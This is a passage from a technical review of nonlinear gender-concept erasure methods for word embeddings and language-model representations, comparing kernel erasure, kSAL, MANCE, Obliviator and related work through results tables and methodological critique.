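None of the nonlinear kernels removed noticeably more gender information than the linear one, and the Laplace kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖₁), removed much less from GloVe. Vargas and Cotterell judged the linear assumption suitable, but noted that another nonlinear method might work better.

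The test had limited power to find curvature. Its nonlinear components came from gendered pairs, which don't include stereotyped words like *nurse*. The kernels may also have been a poor fit. When γ is small, RBF and sigmoid kernels behave almost like a dot product, which would explain why their results barely differ from the linear ones. A Laplace kernel that is too narrow gives a similarity near zero for most pairs of words, so deleting a component hardly affects the rest of the vocabulary. Vargas and Cotterell tried other settings and found little effect, which counts against the kernels being a poor fit, but they don't report the range.

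### Kernel probes after erasure

Two years later, Vargas and Cotterell were among the authors of a study that seems to contradict this result. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, chose the direction to delete by using gender labels instead of pairs. Their procedure solves

min over θ, max over P of Σ_n ℓ(y_n, θ · P x_n),

where y_n is a word's gender label, ℓ measures the error of a prediction, θ is a linear classifier and P is a projection that deletes one direction. Training alternates between adjusting θ to reduce the errors and adjusting P to increase them. The kernel version does the same in a feature space, which the program approximates with 1,024 coordinates. A neural network then learns to turn the result back into ordinary word vectors, an approximate answer to the pre-image problem.

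They tested this on the labelled GloVe words from the INLP study, scaled to length 1. Before deletion, a linear probe and every kernel probe could predict gender with more than 99% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy after deletion. The second column uses a probe with the same kernel and settings as the deletion. The polynomial, RBF and Laplace columns use probes with fixed settings that differ from those of the deletion.

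| Kernel used for deletion | Same kernel and settings | Linear probe | Polynomial probe | RBF probe | Laplace probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 55% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 61% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 65% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 97% |

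After linear erasure, nonlinear probes could still predict gender almost perfectly. The paper's introduction reports accuracy above 99%, but the highest figure in its detailed results is 98%. Kernel erasure gave partial or full protection against a probe with the same kernel and settings, but almost none against other nonlinear probes. Changing only the settings of a polynomial kernel raised the accuracy from 59% to 98%. Combining several kernels did not help.

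Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues explain that each kernel, and each setting of it, defines a different feature space, so deleting a direction in one may not remove the gender information from another. They had hoped to find a single feature space that contained all the gender information, but they found no evidence of one.

Some of the remaining information could come from the network that computes the new word vectors. Its input is the original vector, which still contains gender information, and its output only approximates the intended deletion. Small errors that depend on gender would be enough for a strong probe to detect gender. The vectors in the table's linear row were also computed by such a network, which may be why a neural-network probe reached 97% on them, compared with 81.6% after mean projection.

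### How both findings can hold

Vargas and Cotterell tested whether a nonlinear form of hard debiasing removes more than the linear form, while Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tested whether a nonlinear probe can find gender after a deletion. Such a probe can succeed even if nonlinear debiasing removes no more than linear debiasing. In Vargas and Cotterell's own experiment, the SVM could still identify 75.7% of GloVe words after linear deletion, so gender information remained there too.

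Both studies also found that linear and nonlinear deletion reduce measured associations about equally. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, the WEAT effect size for names with science and arts fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 for every kernel, with the linear kernel at 0.74. Association tests based on cosines detect mainly linear bias and can miss other regularities in the vectors that a trained probe could use.

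The SVM scores are hard to compare. After gender was linearly erased from GloVe, an RBF-kernel SVM scored 96% in one study, 75.7% in another and about 50% after INLP. The researchers deleted different directions and used different training sets, and the kernel's settings matter a great deal, as the failures of transfer show. Any conclusion about curvature that depends on one such score, including Du and Joseph's, is therefore uncertain too.

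### Kernel spectral removal

Shao and colleagues also built kSAL, a kernel version of SAL. It compares a table of similarities between the words with a table of similarities between their labels, and deletes the directions in the feature space that covary most with gender. Deleting two directions reduced accuracy from 100% to 50.2% with a linear kernel, from 99.9% to 44.5% with a polynomial kernel, and from 95.7% to 50.2% with an RBF kernel.

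Each classifier apparently used the same kernel as the deletion, so this may not be the complete solution it looks like. The results from *Kernelized Concept Erasure* suggest that other probes would predict gender much better, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that kSAL only covers the nonlinearity its kernel captures.

kSAL is also expensive. It returns almost as many coordinates as there are training examples, rather than 300, and took about five hours for 15,000 examples in experiments on tweets and biographies. Ordinary SAL took 0.03 seconds on the word vectors. Nor did the deletion reliably make predictions fairer. When a classifier predicted people's professions from their biographies, the polynomial version reduced the typical gap in accuracy between men and women from 0.33 to 0.25, but the RBF version increased it from 0.23 to 0.31.

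### Nonlinear information without a curved manifold

These experiments show that word vectors contain gender information that no linear probe can use, but the word cloud need not be curved for this to happen. Linear guarding only makes the groups' averages equal, so the groups can still differ in how widely they spread.

Suppose male and female words both average zero in 300 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1 for female words and 1.2 for male words. The words fill a flat space, so there is nothing to unfold. The best linear classifier is right about 51% of the time. But the squared vector lengths average 300 for female words and 360 for male words, with standard deviations of about 24 and 29. A classifier that uses only length is therefore right about 87% of the time, close to the neural network's accuracy after INLP.

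Real word vectors could behave like this. Frequent words tend to have longer vectors, and Valentini and Fernandez Slezak found that these words also tend to get male labels. A network that learned to recognise word frequency would then predict gender fairly well.

Scaling every vector to length 1 before deleting the gender component doesn't rule out such a leak. Suppose the component is 0.1 for female words and −0.3 for male words. Deleting it leaves lengths of √(1 − 0.01) = 0.995 and √(1 − 0.09) = 0.954, so gender can be predicted from length alone. This leak comes from a curved surface, since vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere, but rescaling the vectors after the deletion removes the leak without manifold learning.

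There is direct evidence that differences in spread matter, though it comes from language models. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) trained a neural network to find an attribute after LEACE had removed all the linear information. Across 39 combinations of 13 models and three attributes, the network was on average 18.6 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Deleting two more directions, chosen because the groups' variances and covariances differed most along them, cut this to 8.9 points, so a linear correction removed about half of the nonlinear information. Nobody seems to have tried the same correction on GloVe.

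A curved manifold like the nested rings would also leave nonlinear information behind, so premise 3 could still be true. A better test would equalise the groups' averages and covariances, train a neural network on what remains, and check whether unfolding lowers the network's accuracy.

### A "nonlinear geometry" of flat spaces

The title *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* could suggest that such a test already exists. Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, wanted to reduce gender, racial and religious bias together, including stereotypes about groups such as African American women. For each kind of bias i they found K principal components v_i1, ..., v_iK from lists of words, as in hard debiasing. They then looked for the unit vector u closest to all three sets, by maximising

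Σ_i Σ_k (u · v_ik)².

The solution is the first principal component of all the v_ik, which hard debiasing then removes. The "nonlinear geometry" is the intersection of flat subspaces. Every step is linear apart from the usual rescaling to length 1, and the method never bends or unfolds the word cloud.

Cheng and colleagues infer that the biases have a nonlinear relationship because deleting the sum or the mean of the three subspaces worked less well. The sum is three times the mean, so with proper scaling both baselines would delete the same directions. But the two baselines' scores differ, which suggests that at least one deleted the wrong amount. A principal component can also point either way along its line, so adding components from different lists can give arbitrary results.

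The method improved the average distance between group words and stereotyped words. Summed over the three biases, this distance rose from 2.374 to 2.534, compared with 2.481 for the best sequence of separate deletions. But in a program that detects toxic comments, debiasing hardly changed the differences in error rates between groups. The gender score fell from 1.27 to 1.22, while the racial and religious scores each rose by 0.02.

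### Nonlinear erasure in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods try to remove nonlinear information directly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes this task as "largely an open problem". Its method learns a projection that makes the groups' full distributions match, not just their averages. A projection removes directions, so the method can work well only if the nonlinear information lies within a limited number of them.

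In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) use kernels to gradually reduce the statistical dependence between an attribute and the vectors, which lets them track how much useful information is lost along the way. They find that less is lost with more capable models, whose vectors keep different attributes more separate.

MANCE comes closest to the idea behind unfolding, because it follows the manifold without flattening it. It repeats three steps:

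1. Train a neural network to predict the attribute, and find the change to each vector that would affect the prediction most.
2. Run PCA on the vector's nearest neighbours to find a flat patch that approximates the manifold there, and keep only the part of the change that lies in this patch.
3. Delete part of the vector along the resulting direction, moving it no further than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

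The direction can therefore differ between vectors, as premise 3 would require. The full version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and the covariance correction. The table shows how far a new neural network's accuracy in predicting the attribute stayed above the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, when accuracy on another task could fall by at most 3 points. The last column counts the settings where the network came within half a point of always guessing the most common label, out of those that stayed within the 3-point limit.

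| Method | Remaining accuracy above chance | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 points | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE and covariance correction | 8.9 points | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 points | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without flat patches | 9.8 points | 11 of 30 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 points | 32 of 37 |

When accuracy on the information to be preserved could fall by up to 10 points, MANCE++ reduced prediction of the removed attribute to chance in 35 of 39 settings. Gender was harder to remove while preserving profession, because the two are correlated. MANCE++ brought gender prediction to chance in 12 of 13 models when profession accuracy could fall by 5 points, but in only 3 of 13 when it could fall by 1. It took about eight minutes on a powerful graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for LEACE.

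Avitan and colleagues take the fourth row as evidence that respecting the manifold caused the improvement. That version also replaced the individual step sizes with a single one, so the flat patches may not account for the whole difference. They also don't compare the patches with one flat subspace for all vectors. Local patches would help on a flat, low-dimensional sheet as well as on a curved one, so the result doesn't show that the manifold is curved. The scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test data to choose the best stopping point for each setting. They also report two different counts of how often Obliviator stayed within the 3-point limit, 13 settings and 39, so that comparison is uncertain.

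*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) instead uses two neural networks. The encoder turns a vector x into a new vector z, and the decoder is trained to rebuild x from z and the gender label. Since the decoder already has the label, z doesn't need to contain gender, and training penalises any statistical dependence between z and the label.

After the new method was applied to BERT vectors of biographies, nonlinear probes predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. Profession accuracy started between 77% and 81% in earlier experiments with BERT biographies, so the new method probably lowers it by a few points. With vectors from a LLaMA model, gender accuracy stayed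 at about 63%.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and z is fully independent of gender, their method removes all gender information and nothing else. Training only approximates these conditions. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the vector, although small departures from this assumption did little harm in simulations.

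That assumption is especially doubtful for a table of word vectors. Biographies of male and female nurses share a profession but differ in gender, so a method can learn to separate gender from profession. A vocabulary has only one vector for *nurse*, and the word's gender label comes from how people use it. If a word's meaning helps predict that label, a flexible enough probe can infer gender from meaning. Preventing this completely would require removing part of what distinguishes *nurse* from *engineer*, whether the vectors lie on a flat or a curved surface.
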